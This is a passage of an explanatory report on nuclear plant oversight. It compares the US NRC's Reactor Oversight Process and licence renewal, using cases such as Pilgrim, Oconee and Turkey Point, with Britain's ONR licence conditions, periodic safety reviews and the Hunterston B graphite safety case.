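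Plant ownership fits the pattern better. A company with several plants can respond to a finding at one by making the same correction at all of them, and the Southeast had the highest share of plants with such owners. But some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, thought their region pursued minor findings more aggressively. According to GAO, the NRC confirmed in a December 2014 analysis that its regions applied some of the guidance differently.

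GAO's other data suggest that inspectors are a large part of the explanation. From 2001 to 2012, reactors in the Southeast spent an average of 11.4 quarters in Column 2 or worse, and those in the West spent 11.1. The western plants would probably have spent more time in those columns if they had been run much worse. The regions also differed less in the number of serious findings.

This is reassuring about the Action Matrix, since a plant's column seems to depend less on which regional office oversees it. But it makes minor findings a poor early warning, at least for comparing plants in different regions. The low counts might also be more worrying than the high ones. Lochbaum told CBS News that tolerating minor problems prepares the way for major ones.

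### Pilgrim's slide into Column 4

Pilgrim, an Entergy plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, ranked 101st of the 106 reactors in Beyond Nuclear's table, with an average column of 1.69. To tell whether the rating fell before or after the plant was in serious trouble, we need dates as well as the average.

In February 2013 one of Pilgrim's safety relief valves, which release excess pressure from the reactor, failed. The plant also had so many unplanned scrams that year that two indicators turned White. At the time, two Whites in one cornerstone were enough to put a plant in Column 3, and Pilgrim was there by late 2013, according to the NRC (2015).

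The scram indicators later returned to Green, but inspectors concluded in January 2015 that Entergy had not properly worked out why the reactor kept shutting down. They opened two parallel White findings, which kept Pilgrim in Column 3. That same month, another relief valve failed in a similar way. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Increased Oversight at Pilgrim Nuclear Power Plant* says Entergy had not adequately dealt with the problem after the first failure. In September 2015 the agency issued a White finding for this and moved Pilgrim to Column 4.

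The large inspection required in Column 4 includes a review of the NRC's own performance. Bickett (2018), in *Inspection Procedure 95003*, reported that the ROP had given sufficient warning because the NRC had moved the plant to Column 4 before any significant reduction in safety. That standard is generous, because almost any decline short of a dangerous event would meet it.

The review also found that the NRC had missed earlier signs. Licensees have to report certain events and equipment failures to the agency in writing. In 2013 inspectors closed ten of Pilgrim's reports without identifying a performance deficiency, but Bickett's team thought those reports could have led to six findings or violations. The team found similar gaps in 2011 and 2012. In 2013 regional staff discussed whether Pilgrim's problem identification was poor enough to warrant a cross-cutting issue, and the number of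 documented findings influenced their decision. The team concluded that the NRC might have responded differently if the missing findings had been on record.

The region then checked whether other plants had the same problem. *Extent-of-Condition Review in Response to Findings Associated with Inspection Procedure 95003* (Ferdas, 2018) covers a sample of 92 event reports. Ferdas's team found three that should probably have led to a Green finding, and none that would have changed how the NRC oversaw a plant. So the failure was concentrated at the plant that was getting worse, where the missing findings would have been most useful, and was not widespread in the region.

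The Column 4 inspection uncovered more. At a public meeting in January 2017, the leader of the 20-person team said it had identified 10 to 15 apparent violations. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Safety Performance at Pilgrim*, asked what this implied about the safety systems the team had not examined. NRC officials answered that routine inspections would reveal any problems there, and Lochbaum objected that routine inspections had not revealed the ones the team found. He was right, though a team that size would probably find something at a well-run plant too. The NRC also faulted Entergy's efforts to fix a leadership that was "overly tolerant of longstanding and repetitive corrective action program implementation weaknesses", according to the Worcester Business Journal's *NRC says Pilgrim needs no further regulations*, and such weaknesses take years to develop.

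Pilgrim returned to Column 1 in March 2019, after five follow-up inspections, according to the NRC. It closed permanently less than three months later.

On this evidence, the process caught Pilgrim's decline before an accident but well after Entergy's own reports had begun to show it. The current rules would do worse, because Pilgrim had three Whites and no Yellow and would have stayed in Column 2 the whole time under the 2026 edition of the Action Matrix. NRC managers would have had to depart from the matrix to send the team that found the apparent violations. In 2015, managers considered departing from it to give Pilgrim less oversight. They knew that the threshold for Column 3 was about to rise, and discussed with inspectors whether Pilgrim belonged in Column 4. They kept it there, partly because of what the inspectors had seen at the plant.

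### Dangers the colors leave out

Davis-Besse was in Column 1 until workers found the hole in its corroded reactor head. Lochbaum's other example is Oconee, which is downriver from the Jocassee Dam. NRC staff estimated that if the dam failed, the flood would certainly cause all three reactors to melt down. In June 2010 the agency sent the owner a secret confirmatory action letter requiring fifteen steps to reduce the risk, but neither the danger nor the letter affected Oconee's column.

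The two cases are different kinds of failure. At Davis-Besse, the NRC did not see that the plant's performance had declined. At Oconee, the staff knew about the danger from the dam and acted on it. But the colors measure a licensee's failures, not a plant's total risk, so a local resident who looked up Oconee's colors would have learned nothing about the dam.

Lochbaum nevertheless considers the ROP far better than its predecessors. Under SALP, nearly two reactors a year began shutdowns that lasted more than a year to fix safety problems, but only two reactors had such long shutdowns in the ROP's first sixteen years. He acknowledges that the NRC may have become less aggressive, but clearer expectations and quicker ratings may instead have led companies to fix problems before they piled up. The fall in precursors makes the second explanation more likely, although modifications and INPO could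 have had the same effect.

### Whether a good record justifies less inspection

NRC staff argued that performance had improved much faster than inspection had decreased. By their figures, required inspection hours had fallen about 7 percent since 2000, while every measure in the first table had improved by about half or more.

This argument has some merit. Inspection hours changed fairly little over 25 years, so more inspection cannot explain why plants improved. The staff credit better maintenance, extra equipment, and the removal of weak points where one failure could shut down a plant. The extra equipment will remain in place even if inspectors visit less often.

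But steady inspection may have kept the improvement from slipping. How much inspection matters probably depends on the kind of fault. An owner has its own reason to prevent scrams, because a shut-down reactor earns nothing. It has less reason to pay to search for faults in a backup pump that may never have to run in an accident. Inspection is most useful for finding this second kind of fault, which the number of scrams hardly reflects.

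Past differences in inspection are too small to help much in predicting the effects of the 2026 changes. GAO's figures work out to about 2,200 hours per site each year in the West and 2,500 in the Northeast, a gap of roughly 15 percent, while the 2026 changes cut the baseline program by about 43 percent. Except perhaps during the pandemic, no plant has run under the ROP with this little inspection, so the ROP's record cannot show what will happen now.

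The NRC staff plan to assess the new program by December 2028. The commissioners also asked for an assessment of how these changes and the agency's other new rules work together, which is sensible because each cut may look harmless on its own. But by December 2028 the revised baseline program will have been in effect for only about two and a half years, which may be too short to show whether it catches decline early. At Davis-Besse, almost six years passed between the first sightings of boric acid on the reactor head and the discovery of the hole. At Pilgrim, the first event reports that should have led to findings came about four years before the plant was placed in Column 4.

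The numbers will also be small. Suppose the fleet now has eight precursors a year (an invented figure). Two years of data would contain about 16, and chance alone could easily make that 12 or 20. If the true rate rose by a quarter, the expected number would be 20, and reviewers would have no good way to tell a decline in safety from bad luck.

Findings will be even less helpful, because the 2026 changes should reduce their number whether or not plants get worse. The reviewers will have to rely on measures that depend less on inspectors, such as precursors, scrams, and faults discovered when equipment fails.

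The NRC's yearly self-assessment mostly doesn't measure whether the process finds decline early. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that 12 of 17 metrics were green, two yellow and three red. The five that fell short cover matters such as completing baseline inspections, issuing reports and keeping resident offices staffed. The NRC could do well on all five and still miss a plant in decline. The government shutdown in late 2025 affected four of the five, and the agency expects those ratings to recover.

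The NRC could increase inspection again after a "significant" decline in safety performance, but the commissioners did not define "significant." The NRC could decide now how many precursors in a year would lead it to restore the inspection hours it has cut. That would set a fixed response for its own program, as the Action Matrix does for plants.

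## Forty-year licenses and their renewal

The NRC must decide whether a reactor may keep running after its license expires. It mainly reviews how the plant's parts are aging and does not search for everything that years of inspection may have missed, because it presumes that daily oversight has taken care of nearly everything else.

Congress set the forty-year limit in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. No commercial reactor had yet run in the United States, so nobody could estimate from experience how long one would last. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Renewal* attributes the limit to economic and antitrust considerations. The economic reason was that utilities paid off large investments over about forty years, according to *Nuclear License Renewal*, a page by Constellation, the largest owner of American reactors. The antitrust concern was presumably that a license with no end date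 would give the first companies to build reactors a lasting advantage.

The limit still influenced how companies built their plants. Engineers designed some parts for forty years of service, and some safety analyses assumed that the plant would close after that.

The Act allows renewal, and the NRC wrote rules for it in 1991 and revised them in 1995. The rules, 10 CFR Part 54, let the agency add up to 20 years at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. The Robinson plant in South Carolina got its license in 1970. The NRC renewed it in 2004, until 2030, and again in April 2026, until 2050.

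### What goes into an application

The licensee first lists the equipment that matters for safety, including ordinary equipment whose failure could disable a safety system. It then picks out the parts that are both passive, meaning they work without moving or changing state, and long-lived, meaning the licensee does not replace them on a fixed schedule.

For a backup diesel generator, the review covers the buried fuel tank and the pipe leading from it, because they may stay in place for decades and an engine test reveals little about how thin their walls have become. The review excludes the engine because it has moving parts, and the monthly tests should reveal whether it is wearing out. It also excludes the fuel filters, which are passive, because mechanics replace them regularly.

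The NRC explained in its July 2026 proposal to revise the licensing rules that passive parts generally lack easily monitored signs of wear. They are typically more reliable than moving parts, and risk models often give them little weight. But they can still degrade, as the reactor head at Davis-Besse did when it corroded. New kinds of damage can appear, known kinds can progress faster than expected, and one aging process can weaken several parts at once.

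The licensee needs an aging management program for each part in the review. For the fuel tank, its staff might test the fuel for water, drain and clean the tank every ten years, and measure the thickness of its walls. If they found a thin spot, they would enter it in the corrective action program. The NRC publishes a catalog of programs it considers acceptable, so a licensee that adopts one does not have to justify it from scratch.

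The licensee must also address its time-limited aging analyses, which are calculations in the licensing basis that assume a fixed period of operation. An example is an estimate of how many times a pipe can heat up and cool down before it cracks. The licensee can show that the old calculation already covers the extra years, extend it to the new end date, or manage the aging through inspection, repair and replacement.

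The plant's final safety analysis report includes a summary of the programs and analyses, so inspectors have a written record to check against. Before the extra years of operation begin, inspectors confirm that the licensee has put its new programs in place.

### A reactor vessel at 40, 60 and 80 years

No American utility has ever replaced a reactor vessel, the thick steel container around the core. Neutrons from the core strike the vessel wall and slowly raise the temperature below which the steel is brittle. The main worry is an accident in which cold emergency water pours into a hot vessel that is still under high pressure. If the water cooled the steel enough to make it brittle, a small flaw could become a crack through the wall, and the vessel might no longer hold the water that cools the core.

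For pressurized water reactors, the NRC therefore sets a limit on a "reference temperature" that marks the change. The limit is 270°F for the vessel's plates and vertical welds. The standard estimate is

reference temperature = starting value + margin + chemistry factor × f<sup>0.28 − 0.1 log f</sup>,

where f is the number of fast neutrons that have struck each square centimeter of the wall, in units of 10<sup>19</sup>. The chemistry factor depends on how much copper and nickel the steel contains.

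To illustrate the real formula with invented figures, suppose a weld has a starting value of 0°F, a margin of 56°F and a chemistry factor of 160°F, and f rises by 1 every 20 years.

| Years of operation | f | Rise from radiation | Reference temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 190°F | 246°F |
| 60 | 3 | 207°F | 263°F |
| 80 | 4 | 217°F | 273°F |

The original analysis covered 40 years and put the weld 24 degrees below the 270°F limit. For the first renewal, the licensee extends the calculation to 60 years, and the weld still passes. For the second, the licensee extends it to 80 years, and the weld no longer passes because it would reach the limit in about year 73.

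To stay within the limit, the licensee could put older, less reactive fuel at the edge of the core so that fewer neutrons reach the wall. If this halved the exposure after year 60, f would be 3.5 at year 80 and the reference temperature would be about 268°F, just within the limit. The licensee could also do a more detailed analysis under an alternative rule that the NRC adopted in 2010. In 2015 the NRC approved the use of this rule at Palisades, which was expected to reach its limit in 2017.

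Licensees check such estimates by hanging samples of the vessel's steel inside it, closer to the core, and testing them at intervals. A sample that receives radiation three times as fast as the vessel wall shows after about 27 years how brittle the wall will be after 80. These tests become more important as plants age. NRC staff warned in 2022 that the standard formula can underestimate embrittlement at very high exposures, which some vessels will reach only late in an 80-year life.

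### Why the review stops at aging

A renewal applicant does not have to defend its emergency plan, its guards, its assumptions about floods and earthquakes, or its recent color ratings. When the NRC wrote the renewal rules in 1991, it reasoned that its ordinary regulation kept each plant's licensing basis adequate, with aging as the main exception. It also required plants to keep meeting that licensing basis after renewal. Renewal therefore depends on continuing oversight, and weak inspections would weaken the case for a narrow review.

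In May 2012, for example, the NRC renewed Pilgrim's license for another 20 years, and by late 2013 the plant was in Column 3. How well Entergy ran the plant day to day was a matter for the ROP, so this does not mean that the reviewers made a mistake.

The objection is that a reactor can run for 80 years without anyone comparing the whole plant with modern standards. Inspectors compare it with its own licensing basis, and the backfit rule requires the NRC to justify any change to that basis. Renewal would be a natural time to shift the burden of justification to the licensee, since the licensee is making the request. In 2005 Andrew Spano, the county executive of Westchester, New York, where the Indian Point nuclear plant is, petitioned the NRC to judge renewals by the standards for a new license. He wanted the agency to consider, among other things, how many people now lived near the plant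 and whether they could evacuate. The NRC denied his petition the next year.

The NRC replies that a bad evacuation plan is as dangerous in year 39 as in year 41. If the plan makes the plant unsafe, the agency should act at once instead of waiting for a renewal application that may never come. The orders after Fukushima support this argument, because they applied to plants regardless of when their licenses would expire.

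But the reply depends on someone regularly checking whether the licensing basis is good enough, and routine inspections mostly check whether the plant complies with it. On March 21, 2011, ten days after the earthquake in Japan, the NRC renewed the license of Vermont Yankee, a reactor similar in design to those at Fukushima. The renewal review had not covered whether the plant could survive a long and complete loss of power. The NRC took up that question only after the Fukushima disaster forced it to.

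The presumption also had weak support when the NRC adopted it in 1991. The agency was still grading plants under SALP, and the mismatch at Millstone was not yet known. The ROP has since given the presumption better support, but the 2026 cuts remove some of that support, especially the cut in engineering inspections, which are the most likely to find an old design fault.

### Environmental review and hearings

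The safety review and the environmental review are separate, as the NRC's *Revisions to Environmental Review for Renewal of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Licenses* explains. The agency uses a generic environmental statement for effects that are much the same everywhere, so that it doesn't have to study them again at every plant. Staff then add a supplement on local matters, such as the effect of a plant's cooling water on fish. *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (Patel, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld this generic approach in July 2026, in a case about severe accidents.

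People a renewal would affect can ask for a hearing before a panel of judges, but they must raise a specific dispute within the scope of the review. A neighbor could argue that a licensee's inspections of buried pipes would miss corrosion, but not that the evacuation plan is inadequate. She would need a waiver to reopen a question settled in the generic statement.

The hearing rules that the NRC published on November 3, 2026, apply to cases announced on or after December 3. The National Law Review reports that renewals generally go into the middle of three tracks, called "focused", where the agency expects a case to take roughly 11 to 13.5 months. Anyone who requests a hearing must now identify the legal requirement at issue and state whether the application is inadequate or leaves something out. After a set date, anyone who raises a new issue must meet the standards for reopening a closed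 record.

The NRC dropped two harsher proposals, which would have limited representation by people who are not lawyers and made opponents argue the merits of an objection before the judges decided whether to admit it. Both would have been hard on local groups with little money. The deadlines may still be, because a group that needs an expert on metal fatigue has to find one quickly.

### Turkey Point and the second renewal

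In December 2019 the two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida became the first in the country to get a second renewal, which allowed them to run for 80 years in total. Environmental groups objected that the NRC had relied on its 2013 generic statement, although the regulation referred only to applicants for an "initial" renewal. The commissioners rejected this argument in 2020.

On February 24, 2022, after a change in membership, the commissioners accepted it. Their three orders that day affected 13 reactors at six plants, listed in the NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*. The commissioners left Turkey Point's renewed licenses in force but changed the expiry dates from 2052 and 2053 to 2032 and 2033 until the agency had completed a proper environmental review. The reactors kept running, since their first renewals had years left and the dispute did not concern brittle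 steel or worn pipes.

Other applicants had to analyze the issues that the generic statement would have covered themselves, or wait for a new statement. The commissioners approved the new one in May 2024, and it covers a plant's first and second renewals. The NRC restored Turkey Point's second renewals in 2024. St. Lucie, its sister plant, had to wait until April 2026 for its own, according to Florida Power & Light's *NRC Authorizes FPL's St. Lucie Nuclear Plant to Operate for Another 20* (2026).

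The delay was expensive for a problem of wording, and the NRC could have avoided it by amending the regulation before accepting applications. The case also supports holding hearings, because outsiders got a mistake corrected that the agency's staff and a majority of its commissioners had approved.

Nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have had their licenses renewed at least once. By June 2026, 25 reactors at 13 plants had second renewals, according to the Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC accepts Ginna SLR application as Constellation seeks 20-year extension* (2026) reports that the NRC expects to decide on Nine Mile Point 1 by April 2027 and on Cooper by June 2027, and that nine more plants may apply for second renewals in 2027.

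### Running past the expiry date

If a licensee files a complete renewal application at least five years before its license expires, the license stays in force until the NRC makes a final decision. This rule, 10 CFR 2.109, prevents a slow review from shutting down a plant. Indian Point Unit 2 operated under the rule from September 2013 to September 2018.

Diablo Canyon in California needed an exemption from the five-year deadline. Its owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, had agreed in 2016 to close the two reactors when their licenses expired in 2024 and 2025. The deadline had passed by the time California decided in 2022 to keep them open, and the NRC let the company apply late and still keep its licenses in force. The agency renewed them on April 2, 2026, about 17 months after the first was due to expire. They were the 99th and 100th reactor licenses it had renewed (NRC, 2026). The extra 20 years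 count from the old expiry dates, so the new licenses run to 2044 and 2045.

The drawback is that a reactor can enter its fifth decade before the NRC has decided whether the licensee is managing its aging properly. The risk is limited because the technical specifications still apply, inspectors continue to visit, and the NRC can order a shutdown. The NRC's recent reviews have been much quicker, so the rule should matter less for licensees that apply on time.

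### One-year reviews

In December 2023 the commissioners told the staff to return to an 18-month schedule for renewals. The staff began to look less closely at parts of an application that matched existing guidance or earlier reviews. By August 2025 they were also using AI to streamline their safety evaluations, according to the NRC's *License Renewal Progress*. By then, Executive Order 14300 had set a one-year limit for deciding whether an existing reactor may continue to operate.

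Robinson's second renewal was the first the NRC completed under the new timelines, and the fastest in the agency's history. Duke Energy applied in April 2025 and received the NRC's decision in April 2026. Michele Sampson, an NRC licensing official, said that the one-year schedule depends on a high-quality application and that complications could slow a review, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

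A second renewal should be quicker than a first, since the licensee already runs most of its aging-management programs. But speed could worsen a problem that the NRC's inspector general found in 2007. Staff reports on renewals often repeated the company's application almost word for word, so readers could not tell what the staff had verified themselves. If staff now use AI to draft an evaluation from the application, they will need to record their own checks separately.

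### The proposal for forty-year renewals

The July 2026 proposal would change Part 54 more than anything since 1995.

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Longest renewal | 20 years | 40 years |
| Earliest application | 20 years before the license expires | Any time during the current term |
| Start of the renewed license | At once, replacing the old license | When the old license ends |
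| Choice of parts to review | Passive and long-lived parts | The same, or the applicant's own risk-informed alternative |

The third change follows from the first two. The Act limits a license to 40 years, and a renewed license that takes effect immediately includes the time left on the old one. If at most 20 years are left and the renewal adds 20, the total never exceeds 40. A 40-year extension fits within the limit only if it begins when the old license ends.

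Under the proposed rule, a plant now in its first renewal could apply to run for a total of 100 years, and one in its second could apply for 120. The existing catalog of aging programs covers only 80 years of operation, so these applicants would have to look for gaps in it. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh has described the rule as a path to 100 years of operation.

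The NRC argues that most American reactors have run for more than 40 years and that it has found no fundamental gaps in the understanding of aging that licensees could not address. It also points out that renewing a license does not guarantee that the plant will run for the full term. If a reactor vessel sample turned out more brittle than predicted, the licensee would have to respond whether or not a renewal was due.

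This answer is reasonable for damage that an existing program measures, but weaker for damage that nobody expects. In 1991 the NRC justified the 20-year limit as "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what it knew about aging, and the proposal would make those opportunities rarer. The proposal would also let licensees apply much earlier. One of the new reactors at Vogtle has a license that expires in 2062, so its owner could in principle apply now for permission to run until 2102. The NRC would expect the owner of such a new design to explain how it would handle materials with little operating history. It would also require the owner to update the renewed license before the extra years began, but neither step would be a new decision on whether the plant should run.

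Choosing parts by risk has a similar problem. The NRC rejected risk models for this purpose in 1995 because it doubted the data and the models, and both have improved since. But a model based on past failures will rate a pipe as unimportant if pipes like it have never failed, even if all of them are slowly corroding. The NRC recognizes this and would not let an applicant drop a part from the review just because it had been reliable so far.

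Comments on the proposal closed on August 31, 2026, and Nuclear News reported that month that the final rule was expected in December.

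## The British system of site licence conditions and periodic safety review

A British nuclear site licence has no expiry date, but the operator must reassess the whole plant against modern standards about every ten years, which American licence renewal does not require. Between reviews, the reactor can keep running only while the operator can show that it is safe.

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a licence to install or operate a reactor in Great Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the statutory regulator since 2014, grants and enforces these licences. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), each licence names one company and one site, and a company that takes over a plant must apply for its own licence. The same licence can last from construction until the final clean-up. ONR must attach the conditions it considers necessary or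 desirable for safety, and it can change them at any time. Most sites have the same 36 conditions.

ONR can grant a licence before the operator has finished the safety report that justifies construction. At that stage it mainly judges whether the company can manage safety and whether the site is suitable. The operator typically needs separate permission for later major steps, such as pouring the first safety-related concrete and starting the chain reaction. ONR sees an advantage in licensing early, because the project then develops under the licence conditions.

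### "Adequate arrangements"

ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), a 24-page booklet for inspectors, contains all 36 conditions, which include almost no engineering detail. Condition 22, for example, requires the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements to control any modification or experiment" that may affect safety. Under this approach, called goal-setting regulation, the rule sets a result and the operator works out how to achieve it.

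Suppose a British operator wants to put digital governors on both of its diesel generators. Condition 22 requires the operator to have arrangements for classifying modifications by safety significance, but it does not set the number of classes. This operator's procedure has four. Any modification in the top class needs an independent engineer's review, advice from the nuclear safety committee, and ONR's agreement. The governors belong in the top class because a single software fault could stop both diesels.

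The operator must write its arrangements and implement them. A manager who puts the governors in a lower class to save time therefore breaks a licence condition, even though ONR did not write the procedure. If ONR wants more control, it can formally approve part of the procedure, and the operator then needs ONR's approval to change that part.

Condition 22 also covers repairs, replacements and changes to the safety case, so an operator cannot avoid it by calling the work maintenance. The safety committee provides a further check. It must have at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the operation, and the operator must tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice.

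### Safety cases and reasonable practicability

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in its setting. For the diesels, the operator might claim that the plant can lose its outside power without overheating the fuel. The argument is that either diesel can carry the load and that a single fire or flood could not disable both. The evidence includes test records, calculations and drawings of the building.

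The safety argument holds only while certain limits are met, such as both engines being available and starting quickly enough. Condition 23 requires the operator to identify these limits in its safety case and obey them as operating rules. They serve much the same purpose as American technical specifications, but each limit comes from the operator's own argument about its plant.

The legal standard for "safe enough" comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. Regulators usually express this as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Traditionally, an operator must make an improvement unless the cost, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

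In pounds, the modification that failed the American backfit test in the earlier example costs £20 million and has an expected benefit of £10 million. In Britain, the operator multiplies the benefit by a factor that depends on how risky the plant already is. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) gives the factors at the two ends of the scale as 10 and 1. The middle value here is invented.

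| Existing risk | Factor | Highest cost the operator must accept | Is the £20 million modification required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the edge of what is unacceptable | 10 | £100 million | Yes |
| In between | 3 | £30 million | Yes |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 | £10 million | No |

The burden of proof also differs, because the NRC ordinarily has to show that a backfit is worth its cost, while in Britain the operator has to show that an improvement is not worth the cost.

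In practice, operators rarely do this arithmetic. Fingleton found that a large majority of their ALARP assessments were qualitative. Operators more often start from "relevant good practice", meaning established standards and methods for controlling a similar risk.

### Maintenance, shutdowns and staffing

Condition 28 requires a written maintenance schedule for each plant. Qualified people must carry out every test within the scheduled interval and sign a report. Under Condition 30, the operator must shut the plant down for any scheduled work that requires it.

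ONR can agree to a longer interval, and it can also require the licensee to get its consent before restarting the reactor after planned maintenance. An American licensee ordinarily restarts after refueling without asking the NRC.

Condition 36 requires the company to have enough money and staff to operate safely and to control any reorganization that may affect safety. To cut the engineering group that looks after its diesels from twelve people to six, for example, an operator has to classify the change and document why safety would not suffer, and ONR can order it to stop. The NRC sets minimum numbers for control room operators, but its inspectors would probably learn of a cut like this mainly through its effects, such as late repairs or repeated failures.

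### ONR's powers and hold points

The conditions give ONR six formal powers, and an operator that does not comply with them commits an offence.

| Power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Allows a step that the operator may not take without it | Restarting a reactor (Condition 30) |
| Approval | Fixes a rule or arrangement, so that changes need ONR's approval too | An operating rule (23) |
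| Specification | Picks out what needs consent, approval or other action | A stage of a modification (22) |
| Direction | Orders the operator to act or stop | Shutting down a plant (31) |
| Agreement | Permits a departure from a requirement | A longer maintenance interval (28) |
| Notification | Formally tells the operator that a requirement applies | Submitting a safety case before a new plant operates (21) |

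A hold point is a stage that the operator may not pass until ONR releases it. ONR can impose one with its formal powers, but its *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes using those powers as often inflexible and unnecessary. Operators therefore write hold points into their own arrangements, as the company with the digital governors did. These arrangements give ONR what it calls "derived powers", which have no statutory basis. If an operator ignores them, ONR can use its formal powers instead.

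ONR sometimes sets hold points during construction, when no radioactive material is present. One reason is that an operator could otherwise build a poor design and then argue that changing it would cost too much to be reasonably practicable. For example, it is much cheaper to separate two diesel generators on a drawing than in a finished building.

ONR also grades how closely it watches each site, as routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention, considering the hazard on the site as well as the operator's performance. For years, it has given its highest level of attention to the old waste ponds and silos at Sellafield in northwest England, where the condition of the buildings is a danger. This approach could cover a case like Oconee, where the danger from an upstream dam had no effect on the plant's place in the Action Matrix. The drawback is that British operators have no table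 showing which events will raise their grade or exactly what response to expect.

### A periodic safety review, step by step

Condition 15 requires "periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases" but does not specify the ten-year interval, which is established practice in Britain and many other countries.

1. The operator decides on the scope and on which standards to treat as current, and discusses both with ONR.
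2. Its specialists examine the plant's design and condition, its accident analyses, and how the company runs it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide lists 14 subjects, including aging, outside hazards, human factors and emergency planning.
3. They compare the results with modern standards and with experience at other plants, and list the shortfalls.
4. The operator ranks the shortfalls by importance and decides which improvements are reasonably practicable.
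5. It sends ONR a report with a timetable for the improvements. ONR's specialists examine a sample of the work and decide whether the review is adequate.
6. The operator makes the improvements and updates its safety case, and ONR follows its progress.

Suppose a plant from the 1980s has both diesel generators in one building, while a modern plant would put them in two. The operator uses a factor of 3, meaning it must make an improvement unless the cost is more than three times the safety benefit. A second building would cost £60 million and bring a benefit of £4 million, a ratio of 15 to 1, so the operator does not have to build it. A better fire wall between the generators would cost £3 million and bring a benefit of £2 million, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, so the operator must build it.

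The old plant still falls short of the modern standard, but the operator has had to explain why and make the cheaper improvement. However, the operator does most of the review itself and has a reason to find expensive improvements disproportionate. The review's quality therefore depends heavily on whether ONR's specialists can recognize a weak argument.

A successful review does not guarantee ten more years of operation. If the plant's condition gets worse sooner than expected, the operator needs a new safety case, as happened at Hunterston B in Scotland.

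### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

Most British power reactors are advanced gas-cooled reactors. The core is a stack of graphite bricks, which slow the neutrons and form the channels for the fuel and control rods. Radiation and the carbon dioxide coolant gradually change the graphite, and late in a reactor's life the bricks, which nobody can replace, begin to crack at the slots that lock them together.

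A few cracked bricks do little harm, but an earthquake could distort a core with many of them enough to jam control rods or reduce cooling to the fuel.

Hunterston B had two reactors, which began operating in 1976 and 1977. The safety case for Reactor 3 allowed up to 350 cracked bricks out of roughly 3,000. In 2018 EDF, the operator, shut the reactor down, inspected a sample of the channels with cameras, and estimated that the whole core had about 370 cracked bricks. EDF therefore no longer had a valid safety case for running the reactor, although no licence had expired and ONR had not ordered a permanent closure.

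EDF spent more than two years preparing a new safety case that allowed for up to 700 cracked bricks. It used computer models of how a damaged core would move in a severe earthquake, and researchers at the University of Bristol tested a quarter-scale model of a core on a shaking table. ONR allowed Reactor 4, which had fewer cracks, to run for about four months from August 2019. In August 2020 it allowed Reactor 3 to run for about six months. That same month, EDF announced that it would close the station by January 2022, a year earlier than planned, and it met that date.

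Opponents of the restart said that EDF had simply raised the limit after exceeding it. EDF answered that the old limit marked how much damage it had analyzed, and that a core could tolerate much more. This is reasonable if the new analysis is sound, but a company with an idle reactor has a strong motive to find extra margin in its models. The short operating periods gave some protection against a mistake, because EDF had to re-examine the core to justify running the reactor any further.

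For brittle reactor vessels, the NRC instead relies mainly on the 270°F limit in its regulations. A fixed number makes it easier to see when a plant has reached the limit. The British method can deal with damage that has no numerical limit, but it depends much more on the regulator's judgment.

### Skill, predictability and new designs

NRC inspectors can often check compliance by comparing a measurement with the license, while ONR inspectors may have to judge whether an argument about earthquakes and cracked graphite is good enough. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* guides such judgments, but the principles are not sufficient on their own as design standards. Britain has nine operating power reactors to America's 94, so ONR can give each safety case more attention. The NRC would find this harder to do for all 94, especially after losing many of its experienced staff.

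Fingleton found that British regulators and operators also have too few qualified and experienced staff for the planned nuclear program, and argued that the shortage leads to overcautious decisions. An inexperienced inspector may find it safer to ask for another analysis than to accept an unusual argument.

The backfit rule also gives American licensees more certainty about future requirements. In Britain, "good practice" can become stricter as new plants adopt better methods, and ONR can change the licence conditions. An operator can argue that an improvement is disproportionate, but it cannot know years ahead whether ONR will agree. A company refused a licence has no statutory right of appeal, although it can ask ONR to review its own process or go to court.

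Goal-setting should suit new designs better, because it does not require a reactor to have equipment it does not need, such as diesel generators. Many American rules, by contrast, assume a water-cooled reactor, so designers of other types have had to seek exemptions.

British inspectors have sometimes treated an earlier design as the standard for a new one. Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for assessment in Britain with the spent fuel pool high in the building, as is normal for the type. According to Fingleton, some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimeter limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One alternative would have required a 230-meter ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

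Companies also restrict themselves. One operator told Fingleton's team that it had not used modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike the idea. The regulator said nobody had asked it about using the method.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

Fingleton, an economist, led the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the prime minister commissioned in 2025 to find ways to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without reducing safety. In its final report that November, the taskforce made 47 recommendations. It praised Britain's safety record but called the country the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It blamed regulators, government and industry for the expense, and argued that operators with little competition have weak incentives to resist costly demands.

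One of the Taskforce's main criticisms was that safety cases had become so long and technical that people could not "see the wood for the trees", and that operators often wrote them to satisfy the regulator instead of to help their own staff run the plant. This is serious because the operating limits come from the safety case. If consultants write the case and the plant's staff cannot follow it, the company may not understand the limits it must obey.

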